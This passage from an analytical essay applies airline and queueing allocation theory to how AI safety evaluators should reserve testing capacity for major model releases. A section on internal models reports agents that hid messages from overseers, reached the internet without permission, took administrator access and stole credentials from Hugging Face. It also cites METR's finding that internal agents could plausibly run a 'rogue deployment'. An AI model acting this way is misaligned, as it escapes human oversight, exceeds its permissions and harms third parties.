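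If a team doesn't know when releases will stop, the result is a reason not to keep a constant reserve until the end of the year. That team should be more willing to test routine models early than a team that expects the same average number of releases but knows when they will stop.

### When testing improves with practice

In all of these models, testing one release doesn't change the value of testing the next. In practice it can, because testers learn from their work, build tools and find faults in their own methods. *Online Stochastic Allocation with Increasing Returns* (Sun and Lin, 2026) studies allocation when earlier choices make later ones more valuable. Customers arrive one by one, and a seller assigns each to one of m products. Each assignment earns a basic reward plus a bonus that can grow with the number of customers already assigned to that product. The seller knows how likely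 each number of customers is, but not how many will come.

The paper doesn't cover AI testing, but it lists learning by doing among the causes of increasing returns. By analogy, the products could be testing programmes and the customers could be models. Suppose an established programme has room for one more model, and testing it would yield a benefit of 1. A new programme has room for two models. Testing the first would yield nothing because the testers are still learning, but testing the second would yield 10. One model is available now, and another will follow with a probability of one half. A greedy team, which chooses the largest immediate benefit, uses the established programme and gets a total of 1. A team that starts the new programme gets 5 on average. If the second test yielded 1,000 instead of 10, the greedy team would still get 1, while the other team would average 500. A greedy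 team can therefore do arbitrarily badly compared with one that starts the new programme.

Sun and Lin prove that the seller can guarantee half the hindsight optimum if all products have the same bonus pattern. The seller compares filling the products with the highest basic rewards first with filling the largest products first, and chooses whichever plan earns more on average. The first plan earns the most possible from basic rewards and the second earns the most possible from bonuses, so together they earn at least the optimum, and the better one earns at least half of it.

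If the bonus patterns differ across m products, the seller can guarantee at most 1/m of the optimum. One product might pay off after two customers, another after five and a third after ten, and the seller has to commit to one before knowing how many customers will come. If each product's bonus grows by smaller and smaller steps, the seller again has guarantees that don't depend on m. It can secure 25% of the optimum with a fixed plan or 39% with a randomized one, without knowing the odds for the number of customers. If it knows those odds, and the chance of another customer never rises over time, it can secure half.

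The analogy is loose because Sun and Lin's customers are all alike, and the seller decides where to send them. A testing team receives models of unequal importance and may want to turn some away. The paper therefore doesn't show how large a reserve should be when testers learn as they work.

A rough calculation suggests that practice may not change the reserve much. In the earlier example, with six slots and an average of two major releases, the team should still protect three slots if every routine test makes each later major test worth 0.5 more, although protecting two would now do almost as well. Practice gives the team a reason to test more routine models, but it also raises the value of the slots held for major ones. Reserving every slot would give the team no practice, and testing greedily would leave it no slots in which to use what it had learned.

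### Is a share of the optimum the right goal?

Worst-case methods need very little information. To use Ball and Queyranne's cap, a team needs to know only the possible values and its number of slots, and the guarantee holds for every sequence of releases, not just on average. In a talk also called *Toward Robust Revenue Management*, Queyranne (2007) recommended using the approach to complement statistical methods when change or uncertainty is significant. AI development seems to fit that description. But a team may give up value in likely years to protect itself in very unlikely ones. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with no worst-case guarantee could still do well on average.

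Under the competitive ratio, equal percentage losses also count as equally bad. In the seven-slot example, the capped team gets 57% of the optimum in both the quietest and the busiest year. It loses 3 in the quietest year, the value of three routine tests, and 12 in the busiest, the value of three major ones. The loss in the busiest year is worse if a missed major release could lead to a disaster.

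A team could instead minimize its largest possible regret. *Robust Controls for Network Revenue Management* uses this goal for airlines, and *Revenue Management with Limited Demand Information* considers it alongside the competitive ratio. If a team has n slots, opens a share s of them to routine releases, and counts a routine release as r and a major one as 1, its regret is n × r × (1 − s) in the quiet year and n × s × (1 − r) in the busy one. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, so the share of slots open to routine releases should equal the value of a routine release relative to a major one (s = r).

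| Value of a major release (routine = 1) | Routine share for the best competitive ratio | Routine share for the smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 57% | 25% |
| 20 | 51% | 5% |
| 100 | 50% | 1% |

The cap based on the competitive ratio hardly changes with the stakes. Even if testing a major release is worth 100 times as much as testing a routine one, a team that follows this cap will open half of its slots to routine releases. The cap based on regret falls proportionally as the stakes rise.

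Other goals lead to different policies. The table shows how many routine releases a team with seven testing slots should be willing to test if at least seven routine releases come first and up to seven major ones may follow.

| Goal in the worst case | Most routine tests out of seven slots |
|---|---|
| Highest total value of tests | 7 |
| Highest share of the hindsight optimum | 4 |
| Smallest regret | 1 or 2 |
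| Smallest total value of untested releases | 0 |

With the same slots and values, the best worst-case policy depends on whether a team counts the benefits of testing or the dangers that testers miss. A team that wants the highest total value in the worst case should be greedy, because its worst year has no major releases. If it instead wants to leave as little value as possible untested, it should reserve everything, because its worst year then has many major releases. Regret is the same under both ways of counting, which is a good reason to prefer it to the competitive ratio.

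If missing one danger is worse than skipping many routine tests, a team without a forecast should reserve more slots for major releases than Ball and Queyranne's cap would. But if no major release comes, a team that allows only one routine test out of seven slots will leave the other six empty.

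## Do model releases arrive the way the theorems assume?

Rules that rely on a forecast, such as Littlewood's, usually treat releases as independent of one another and their values as stable. They also assume that nobody picks the releases in response to the team's decisions. Nearly all the theorems, including the worst-case ones, assume that the team is watching the right stream of requests and can't undo a decision. Each of these assumptions failed to some extent in 2025 and 2026. Some failures make a calculated reserve too small and others make it too large, so a team can't correct for them all by adding a slot or two.

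### Releases that come together

AI developers often release models within days of each other, as they did with the three models of September 22, 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, as the research group Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in the middle of the month. An evaluator's records show similar batches. In the update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the entry for August 6, 2025 adds GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Opus 4.1, and the entry for February 20, 2026 adds Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. (The log gives the dates when METR published its results, which can be well after a release.)

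Shared dates are weak evidence by themselves, because coincidences are common. If 20 releases fell in random weeks of the year, there would be about a 98% chance that at least two shared a week. With six major releases, the chance would be 26%.

Common causes are better evidence that releases depend on one another. Developers watch their rivals, and a single shock can delay several models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. A shared slowdown produces a period with few releases, perhaps followed by one with many.

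The Poisson forecast behind the earlier three-slot reserve can't represent this. *Revenue Management with Calendar-Aware and Dependent Demands* (2024) explains that in the standard airline model, which assumes a small chance of a request at each step, the total number of requests over a period is always roughly Poisson, and different periods are independent. A team therefore can't use such a model to express a forecast like "probably none, but possibly four".

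Suppose four developers each have an even chance of launching a major model this year. If they decide independently, the average is two launches and the team should protect three slots, the same as under the Poisson forecast. But if all four are waiting for the same thing, such as a new generation of chips, there will be either no launches or four, with equal chance. The average is still two, but the chance of needing the fourth slot is now one half, compared with 14% under the Poisson forecast. Keeping that slot is therefore worth 2, and the team should protect all four.

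| Value of a major release (routine = 1) | Slots to protect, Poisson forecast | Slots to protect, none or four |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 |

In the top row, a routine test is worth 0.6 of a major one. The Poisson forecast gives an 86% chance of at least one major release, so the team should protect one slot. With the burst, the chance is 50%, which is below 0.6, so the team should protect none. Ignoring clusters therefore makes the reserve too small when major releases matter moderately more than routine ones, and too large when the two are close in value. It also makes the reserve too large in the bottom row, because a fifth major release can't happen.

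If the burst forecast is right, a team with six slots and major releases worth 4 loses fairly little by protecting three slots instead of four. It averages 9 with three slots protected, 10 with four, and 6 under the greedy policy.

A burst also changes how the reserve should shrink during the year. Suppose that all four releases would come in the same week, and that any week is equally likely. Under Littlewood's rule, the team should keep all four slots reserved until the end of August, when the chance that a burst is still to come falls to one quarter, and then open them all to routine releases. If the releases were independent, the reserve would instead fall gradually from three slots to one over the same period. If the burst comes in March, the team should open any remaining slots immediately.

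The calendar-aware paper addresses this problem with a model that starts from a forecast of arrivals for each interval, such as a week, and doesn't require them to follow a Poisson distribution. Large companies can't easily calculate the best policy for such a model, so the paper provides an approximation with a guaranteed level of performance. A team with six slots can instead work backwards from the end of the year, as before, while tracking whether a burst has begun.

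A team can make full use of four reserved slots in the same week only if it has enough staff to run four tests at once. METR reports that measuring one model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete, typically takes at least one to two weeks. A team that runs one such test at a time would need at least four to eight weeks for four models, while developers often allow about one week. If the team has enough experts for only two tests at once, it should never reserve more than two slots for a burst, whatever the forecast. Hiring enough experts for four would leave most of them with little to do in a quiet month.

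### Models that share a base

Models that arrive together are often closely related. A developer may train one large base model and release several versions of it, with different sizes, safeguards or prices. A flaw in the base is likely to appear in every version, so the team learns from the first deep test much of what it would learn from testing the others.

This can reverse the effect of a burst. Suppose the four possible major releases are versions of one model, so that the first test is worth 4 and each later one is worth 1. The first protected slot is worth half of 4, or 2, which is more than a routine test. The second is worth only half of 1, or 0.5, so the team should protect one slot instead of four. A team that counts product names will keep too large a reserve if the names belong to one family. It should first count families, then decide how many versions differ enough to need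 their own test.

Shared origins also weaken the prophet inequality. Its guarantee falls from one half to 1/n when the n values can depend on one another in any way. *Prophet Inequalities via Linear Programming* (2026) traces this result to Hill and Kertz and extends it to a team with several kinds of limited resource.

A series of model generations shows how badly the team can do compared with the prophet. The first release is worth 1. Each release has a one-in-ten chance of leading to another worth ten times as much, and otherwise the series ends, with at most four releases. A team that waits for the third release has a 1% chance of getting 100, which averages 1. Any other choice also averages 1. The prophet always picks the last release that appears and averages 3.7, so the team gets 27% of the optimum. With rarer and larger jumps, the team's share falls towards one quarter.

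Whether the team can be guaranteed a good result depends on how the releases' values are related. Correa and colleagues study releases whose values are each the sum of a shared part and an individual part. The team earns the shared part whichever release it tests, so its choice affects only the individual part, and it can secure a fixed share of the optimum however many releases there are. But they also prove that no useful guarantee is possible in general once the values can contain products of two random quantities, as they do when each generation's value is a random multiple of the last one's.

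Both forms are plausible for AI. A weakness in a base model's safety training might add roughly the same danger to every version. A more capable base model might multiply the danger of whatever tools a developer attaches to it. In the second case, there may be no rule that works well for a team with one testing slot, and small adjustments to its reserve won't help.

### Rising stakes

So far, a major release has been worth 4 whether it comes in January or December. But AI capabilities have risen quickly. METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) announced a revised set of tasks, it reported that the longest horizon in its original data had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

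Recent models have moved faster than that. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March the forecast already felt much too conservative. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR now warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

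The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend after allowing for errors in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although one kind of error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

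Other measures also show fast progress. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to an Epoch AI data insight from September 2026. *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. In the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

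Nobody knows how closely the value of a safety test follows these scores. If that value also doubled every seven months, a major release seven months away would be worth 8 to test instead of 4, while today's routine release would still be worth 1. With an average of two major releases, the team should then protect four slots instead of three. Ignoring the trend would make the reserve one slot too small, but this would lower the team's average total by less than 1%.

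A change in the number of major releases causes a larger loss. If the team expects two and the true average is four, it protects three slots when it should protect five, and loses about 11%. If a slowdown cuts the average to one, the team protects three slots when it should protect two, and loses about 9%. Faster progress could raise the number of releases, and the training slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic could lower it.

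Even specialists have struggled to forecast the pace of AI progress. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI itself accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. A testing team that sets its reserve in January should therefore expect to revise its forecast well before the summer.

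Rising stakes can also give a team reason to keep postponing its tests. Suppose one model arrives each month, and the value of testing the newest model starts at 1 in January and doubles every seven months. A team with one testing slot for the year should wait until December, when the test is worth about 3. But if the team could carry the slot into the next year, it would have the same reason to wait again, and it would never test anything. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming a fixed end date. In practice, expert hours expire, which also limits how long a team can usefully wait.

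Treating the stakes as stable may still be reasonable. A model that was at the frontier in January may be ordinary by December, because testers have seen several like it and defenders have had time to prepare. If the value of a test depends on how far a model goes beyond the models people already know, testing a major release can remain about four times as valuable as testing a routine one, even as both become more capable. But the value rises with capability if it depends on the absolute harm a model could do. A team needs to decide which measure of value it is using before it adjusts its reserve for the trend.

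### Learning from last year's releases

One recent theorem comes close to solving the problem of changing odds. Feng, Jiang and Wang (2026), in *Non-Stationary Online Resource Allocation*, let the odds change arbitrarily from one period to the next. The decision-maker doesn't know the odds and has only one past observation for each period. For a testing team, these observations could be a list of what arrived in each month of the previous year.

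In the simplest version, the list also shows how much each request was worth. The method counts last year's requests of each type and estimates how their values varied. It then calculates what share of each type the available capacity could have served, and sets each type's cut-off to accept that share. When every test takes one slot, the team tests any release worth more than the cut-off that would have just filled its slots last year. If a team has six slots and last year's sixth most valuable release was worth 3, the cut-off is about 3. The rule uses only the year's totals, so it doesn't matter whether the important releases come in spring or autumn.

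Over T periods, this rule's regret grows no faster than √T times log T. An earlier method by Ghuge and colleagues also needed only one observation per period, but its regret could grow about as fast as T^(5/6) when capacity grows in proportion to T.

The theorem handles a pattern that changes within the year, provided the pattern repeats from one year to the next. An online shop can learn about this November's sales from last November's, since both include the same shopping festival. But last November's AI models are a poor sample of this November's. If every release is worth twice as much as a year ago, a cut-off of 3 will select models that would have been worth only 1.5 last year. The team will use its slots too early and have too few left for the rest of the year. It could scale up last year's values to match the trend, but it would then depend on a forecast again.

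A testing team may not even know how valuable a deep test of last year's releases would have been, because it learns that largely by running the test. Feng and colleagues also study records that show the type of each past request but not its value. They prove that, without further assumptions, any policy's regret can grow in proportion to T, so the team may keep losing a fixed share of the optimum however long it continues. If every type of request has at least some minimum chance of appearing in each period, a policy that learns the values as it goes and recalculates its cut-offs at every step can reduce the regret to order (log T)³.

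That extra condition excludes new kinds of models, the releases that matter most to safety testers. For a small team facing 20 releases, (log T)³ is about 27, and a loss of that size could exceed the value of testing every release if most were routine. The theorem still requires each period's request to be independent of the others, so it doesn't cover bursts.

### Developers choose the dates

AI developers decide when to launch a model, what to call it and how many versions to sell, and they can make these decisions knowing a good deal about an evaluator's schedule. An airline's customers, by contrast, don't usually plan their trips around its seat limits.

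Developers have used their control over timing for good reasons. OpenAI delayed some of its training after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Beware delaying public deployment* recounts that Anthropic had been using Claude Mythos internally since February 24 and had not released it to the public four months later. Governments can also change release dates. The same essay describes US export controls that delayed Claude Fable and restrictions on the release of GPT-5.6.

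A developer could also use its control over release order to reduce scrutiny. Suppose it has an update worth 1 and a major model worth 4 ready, and an evaluator has one slot. If the order were random, a greedy evaluator would test the major model half the time and average 2.5. If the developer always offers the update first, the greedy evaluator always gets 1. Littlewood's rule assumes this order, which can occur by chance but which a developer can also choose deliberately.

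Reservation protects against this trick but makes others possible. A developer that doesn't want a deep test can describe a major model as a modest update, which leaves the reserved slot empty and makes the reserve too large. It can also wait for the reserve to run down, since the best reserve shrinks towards the end of the year on a schedule that anyone with the same forecast can calculate. A developer that wants the credibility of an outside test can present an ordinary update as a breakthrough, which takes a slot meant for a more important model and makes the reserve too small.

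There is little public evidence that developers time releases to avoid tests. The September 22 launches could reflect a race between rivals or a coincidence. Axios describes companies as racing to bring new models to market, which would give them reason to launch soon after a competitor whether or not the testers are ready.

Ball and Queyranne's cap holds up better against this kind of strategy than the forecast-based rules do. Its guarantee holds even if somebody who has read the rule chooses the sequence, as long as the team doesn't randomize its decisions, so the team can safely publish its cap. But the guarantee is a share of the best result for the releases that came, not for the different models the developer might have released under a stricter or looser cap. It also assumes the team can tell a major release from a routine one.

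A developer's own safety staff can forecast releases much more easily because they know which models are in training and roughly when each will be ready. With six slots and an average of two major releases, a team that knew the exact number of releases in advance would achieve an average value of 12.0. The best an uninformed team can do is 10.1, so knowing the pipeline raises the value of the team's work by about 18%. Outsiders could get much of this benefit if developers confidentially shared their release plans, even approximate ones.

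An outside evaluator also has to combine several companies' plans. Busy and quiet periods at different companies partly cancel out if the plans are independent, but if companies respond to each other, the evaluator faces the bursts described above, while each company's own staff have only their own models to test. Even company staff can't fully predict their own schedules, since OpenAI's staff could not have planned in June for the training delays that followed the July breach.

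### What counts as an arrival?

The examples so far count a model as arriving when it is about to be released. But a model can do harm while its developer is training it, testing it or using it internally, so public releases may be the wrong arrivals to count.

The Hugging Face breach is the clearest case. According to OpenAI (2026), it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) names the prototype Internal Model 1 and identifies it as the main driver of the attack.

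| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the software store |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the store, and agents find a new way to leave messages and reach the internet |
| July 11 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
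| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI's security staff to the activity |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in the breach |

An earlier alert had come on June 27. On-call staff traced suspicious activity to agents using the improvised message board but decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

An evaluator that had reserved a slot for OpenAI's next public release would still have been holding it during the attack. Internal Model 1 would never have been in the queue, however large the reserve. Its first known warning sign came during training, two months before the breach. The breach happened during a safety test that OpenAI ran without its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. A deep test can therefore be dangerous, which the allocation model leaves out by giving every test a positive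 value.

Well before this, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) called for developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier and to forecast capabilities before training begins. It warned that internal use could pose unacceptable risks, and that even storing a powerful model could be a security threat because someone might steal it.

Internal models may also get less scrutiny than public ones. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said in September 2026 that they "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan added that the evaluations that developers publish before a release may not represent how they have actually used the model.

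The gap between internal and public models can last for months. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, compared Anthropic's best internal and public models on each day from late February to late September 2026, using a capability index from a METR report. The internal model was ahead by about five points on average. Brinton proposes allowing companies to use only publicly released models for their own AI research. Under that rule, the public queue would also cover the models used for the most influential internal work, but it would still miss harm during training and testing.

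Current laws mostly impose duties when a model is deployed publicly. *Beware delaying public deployment* cites California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a transparency report, covering catastrophic risks and any third-party evaluations, before they release a frontier model to the public. The essay argues that delaying a release without also slowing internal use may do harm, because it widens the gap between what companies have and what outsiders can study. The same objection applies to a testing team that reserves capacity for public launches, because the company may already have been using the model for months to help build its successor.

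If internal models count as arrivals, a forecast that counts only public releases is too low. A team that expects two major public releases and two major internal-only models should protect five of its six slots instead of three. It would also need those slots earlier. To test Mythos before its first wide internal use, a team would have needed free staff in February, months before any public launch.

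An evaluator can test such models only if it has access to them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without humans knowing.

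METR has also moved away from organizing its work around single models. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans for periodic assessments of the risk from each company as a whole, drawing on tests of the most advanced models, real-world evidence and information requested from the company. The evaluator chooses most of the dates for such assessments, so it has much less need to forecast when models will arrive, though it may still want spare capacity for incidents.

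### Can a decision be undone?

In the theorems, a rejected request can't be accepted later, but METR can still test an AI model it first passed over. METR warns that, because its capacity is limited, it may skip some releases or measure them only some time after launch. Its page, as last updated in May 2026, gave no time horizon for some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, but METR could still have measured them later.

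Testing a model after launch is less useful than testing it before, because the model may already have harmed people. The difference is smaller if the developer can still act on the findings. Many companies release models in stages, first to their own staff, then to selected partners and finally to the public. A team that misses the chance to test Mythos in February can still find a flaw in May, before the public has access. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also add safeguards or withdraw the model after release. Brinton's comparison includes a period in which Claude Fable was rolled back.

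For open-weight models, however, the assumption that a decision is final is close to true. Once a developer has published a model's files, as with gpt-oss-120b, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't recall the model.

The effect on the reserve depends on which releases can still benefit from a later test. Suppose the team expects two major releases on average and will be able to run a test after launch that is worth 60% as much as a test before launch.

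| What a test after launch can recover | Loss from missing a routine release | Loss from missing a major release | Slots to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 60% for both kinds | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 60% for major releases only | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 60% for routine releases only | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |

If developers release major models in stages and routine updates all at once, treating release decisions as final makes the reserve too large. If the major releases are open-weight models and the routine ones are hosted services, treating decisions as final makes the reserve too small. If both kinds of release are equally easy to reverse, the reserve is the same as it would be if decisions were final, but a mistake does less harm.

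A rollback can't reverse what a model has already done. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted Internal Model 1 after the breach, but by then its agents had taken passwords and other credentials from Hugging Face's servers.

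## What changes when slots come back and a release can wait?

A testing team that takes on a model is busy for a few weeks and then free again, whereas an airline that sells a seat on a flight has one fewer until departure. A slot consists mostly of working time, which can't be stored, so a team with six slots for the year can't keep them all for December, as the earlier examples implied it could. Such a team reserves capacity by keeping people free in the weeks when a major release might come.

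### How long a test blocks the team

Suppose a team runs one test at a time, tests take three weeks on average, and any model that finds the team busy goes out untested. If the team tests a routine release, it earns 1 and can't start anything else until the test ends. Turning the release away is better only if a major one is likely to arrive in the meantime. The team should therefore test the routine release if

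1 ≥ 4 × P(a major release arrives before the test ends).

This is Littlewood's rule for a team's last slot, except that the probability covers the length of one test instead of the rest of the year. If major releases come at random, once every m weeks on average, the probability is 3/(3 + m). This formula assumes exponential test lengths, meaning a test is as likely to finish tomorrow whether it began yesterday or a month ago. When m is nine, the probability is one quarter, so the team should turn routine releases away only if major ones come more often than once every nine weeks.

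A team that treats its time as a fixed number of slots will reserve far too much of it. Suppose a model arrives every four weeks on average and a quarter of models are major, so a major one arrives every 16 weeks on average. The chance of at least one major release within a year is 96%, and a team with a single slot for the year should save it for one. But the chance of a major release during a three-week test is only 16%. A team that is free again after each test should accept every model it has time for, which yields 13.0 a year on average, compared with 10.9 if it tested only major releases.

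Money can be saved for later, and so can computing credits until they expire. If the same team had funding for only six tests a year, it might have to refuse a routine model even while its testers were free, because the money could pay for a test of a major release in the autumn. With an average of 3.25 major releases a year, Littlewood's rule would set aside funding for four tests. A team therefore needs to know which resource it will run out of first, because the methods for airline seats suit a shortage of money, while a shortage of people calls for a rule based on who is free today.

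### Trunk reservation

An evaluator with several teams can keep some free while the others work. Telephone companies had the same choice with trunks, the lines between their exchanges. Under trunk reservation, a less important call gets a line only if more than a set number are free, while an important call can take any free line. Bruce Miller proved in 1969 that a rule of this form is the best possible for a group of identical servers, such as telephone lines or testing teams. The proof assumes that requests arrive at random, that none of them wait, and that every kind of request takes equally long on average.

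Suppose an evaluator has two teams, and the companies it works with offer it an average of one model a week. Each test again takes three weeks. A quarter of the models are major, so there are 13 major releases and 39 routine ones a year.

| Teams kept free for major releases | Major releases tested per year | Routine releases tested per year | Value per year | Time the teams are busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
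| 0 (greedy) | 6.1 | 18.4 | 42.8 | 71% |
| 1 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 48.2 | 51% |
| 2 | 11.2 | 0 | 44.8 | 32% |

The evaluator does best if it starts a routine test only when both teams are free. It then earns 13% more than under the greedy policy, although its teams are idle about half the time. Keeping both teams free for major releases would add only one major test a year but eliminate nearly eight routine ones. With a third team and the same releases, keeping one team free would still be the best rule, but the gain over the greedy policy would shrink to 4%.

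Mathematicians have also studied how much such an evaluator loses by not knowing what will arrive next. Xie, Gurvich and Küçükyavuz answered this for large systems in 2025. Bray (2026), in *An Ω(log(N)/N) Lookahead is Sufficient to Bound Costs*, examines the simplest version, with N servers, two classes of customer and no queue. Arrivals grow in proportion to N. The servers must have enough time for all the important requests but not for all requests, as in the two-team example. The hourly gap between the best policy and an idealised system, in which work arrives and leaves in a perfectly even flow, then grows as log N.

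Bray proves that this growing loss comes entirely from not knowing the future. A manager who could foresee every arrival and completion would lose only a bounded amount per hour, however large the system. That manager wouldn't need a growing reserve of idle servers to absorb busy spells. The system turns away so many low-value requests that the manager could let one in whenever a server would otherwise be idle, and refuse them all when a busy spell was coming.

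The manager doesn't need to see far ahead, either. According to Bray, it is enough to foresee a period with on the order of log N arrivals. For an evaluator, this suggests that a few weeks' notice of launches could be more useful than a forecast for the whole year. However, the theorem is about very large systems. With the numbers from the two-team example, Bray's formula gives about 135 years of notice. That much notice is guaranteed to be enough, and a small evaluator would surely need far less, but we can't tell from the theorem how much less.

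### Booking tests in advance

A developer may give an evaluator notice of a launch and then miss the date. Hotels have a similar problem with guests who book but don't come. Ao, Fu and Simchi-Levi (2024), in *Two-stage Online Reusable Resource Allocation*, model a hotel that takes advance bookings, loses some to cancellations, and can fill empty rooms with walk-in guests. The manager may accept more bookings than there are rooms, but pays a penalty for each guest who arrives and can't get one. At some point the manager calls the guests to confirm and from then on knows who will come.

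For an evaluator, the bookings would be test dates promised to developers, and the walk-ins would be models it can test at short notice, such as open-weight models that are already public. In the hotel model, regret depends on the supply of walk-ins. If there are enough of them, which the paper calls a busy season, a policy that keeps a safety margin against overbooking has bounded regret, however many days it runs and even if the hotel is small. If there are too few, every policy's regret grows in proportion to the number of days. Regret falls exponentially with the time that remains after a confirmation call.

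Suppose a team has room for one test in October, and two developers each have an even chance of delivering a major model on time. Testing a major model is worth 4, and testing a routine model, which is always available to fill a gap, is worth 1. Promising the place to one developer gives an average value of 2.5. Promising it to both gives 3.25 minus a quarter of the harm from breaking a promise, because both models arrive a quarter of the time. Double booking is therefore worthwhile only if that harm is less than 3, and an evaluator that depends on developers' goodwill may well judge it to be greater.

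The hotel model assumes that guests cancel independently. If an industry-wide slowdown delays both models, the team in the example is less likely to fill the place with a major release, and double booking loses its advantage.

### Letting models queue

In all these examples, a model that can't get a test immediately or on its promised date is released untested. Now suppose that models wait their turn. A model arrives every four weeks on average, and one team again takes an average of three weeks per test. METR's active work on GPT-5 took about that long, according to miclchen's list.

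The team is busy for a share ρ = 3/4 of the time. It seems to have a quarter of its time to spare, but models sometimes arrive close together and some tests run long, so a queue forms anyway. With random arrivals and exponential test lengths, the standard formula for a queue with one server gives an average wait of

W = ρ × s / (1 − ρ) = 0.75 × 3 / 0.25 = 9 weeks,

where s is the average length of a test. A developer would have its results 12 weeks after handing over the model. The wait is also very sensitive to the load. If models came every three and a half weeks instead of every four, it would double to 18 weeks, and if they came as often as every three weeks, the queue would keep growing without limit.

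The team can shorten the wait for major releases by moving them to the front of the queue. If it doesn't interrupt tests that have already begun, a major release must first wait for any current test to finish. A test is under way three quarters of the time and, because test lengths are exponentially distributed, has an average of three weeks left to run. This part of the wait averages R = 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 weeks.

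The release also waits for any major releases ahead of it. One arrives every 16 weeks and takes three weeks to test, so major releases use a share ρ(M) = 3/16 of the team's time. If their average wait is W(M), then W(M)/16 of them are in the queue at a typical moment, and testing those takes 3/16 × W(M) weeks. Hence W(M) = R + ρ(M) × W(M), which gives

W(M) = R / (1 − ρ(M)) = 2.25 / 0.8125 = 2.8 weeks.

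A routine release has to wait for everything ahead of it, and also for any major releases that arrive later and overtake it. Its average wait is

W(R) = R / ((1 − ρ(M)) × (1 − ρ)) = 2.25 / (0.8125 × 0.25) = 11.1 weeks.

Giving major releases priority cuts their wait by more than six weeks and lengthens the wait for routine ones by about two. It adds no capacity, and the average wait over all models is still nine weeks. Priority is worthwhile whenever a week's delay matters more for a major release than for a routine one.

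The team could go further and pause a routine test when a major release arrives, or it could stop testing routine releases altogether.

| Rule | Average wait, major | Average wait, routine | Time the team is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 9.0 weeks | 9.0 weeks | 75% |
| Major releases go first | 2.8 weeks | 11.1 weeks | 75% |
| Major releases go first and interrupt routine tests | 0.7 weeks | 11.8 weeks, including interruptions | 75% |
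| Only major releases get tests | 0.7 weeks | Never tested | 19% |

Complete reservation, in the last row, gets major releases tested no sooner than a priority rule that lets them interrupt routine tests, and it leaves the team idle four fifths of the time. When releases can wait, priority can therefore replace much of what reservation does. The table leaves out the drawbacks of interrupting. Testers may have to repeat work when they return to a routine model, and the developer's permission to use it may have expired. But even without interruptions, priority shortens the wait for major releases by most of the amount that reservation would.

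If every test took exactly three weeks, all the waits in the first two rows would halve, because no release would get stuck behind an unusually long test. An evaluator that can hold its tests to a fixed length can therefore shorten the queue without working any faster.

The case for priority weakens if only routine releases wait. This may be the most realistic case, since a company can agree to let testers examine an update some weeks after launch but is unlikely to move the launch of its most important model. Suppose a major release goes out untested unless the team is free when it arrives. A greedy team then tests 57% of major releases if routine ones don't wait either, but only 37% if they do, because there is always more routine work in the queue. If the team can interrupt routine tests, the figure rises to 84%. If it can't, it has to keep some time free for major releases, so reservation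 matters again.

### Hospital scanners

Scheduling hospital scans is a problem that falls between the airline's and the telephone company's. In 2008, Jonathan Patrick, Martin Puterman and Maurice Queyranne published a method for booking patients of different priorities onto a hospital's diagnostic scanner. Each priority class has a target maximum wait. A hospital can't profit by turning patients away, so the method is designed to meet these targets at a reasonable cost, using overtime when ordinary hours run out. It books less urgent patients later, but still within their target wait, which leaves earlier appointments open for urgent ones.

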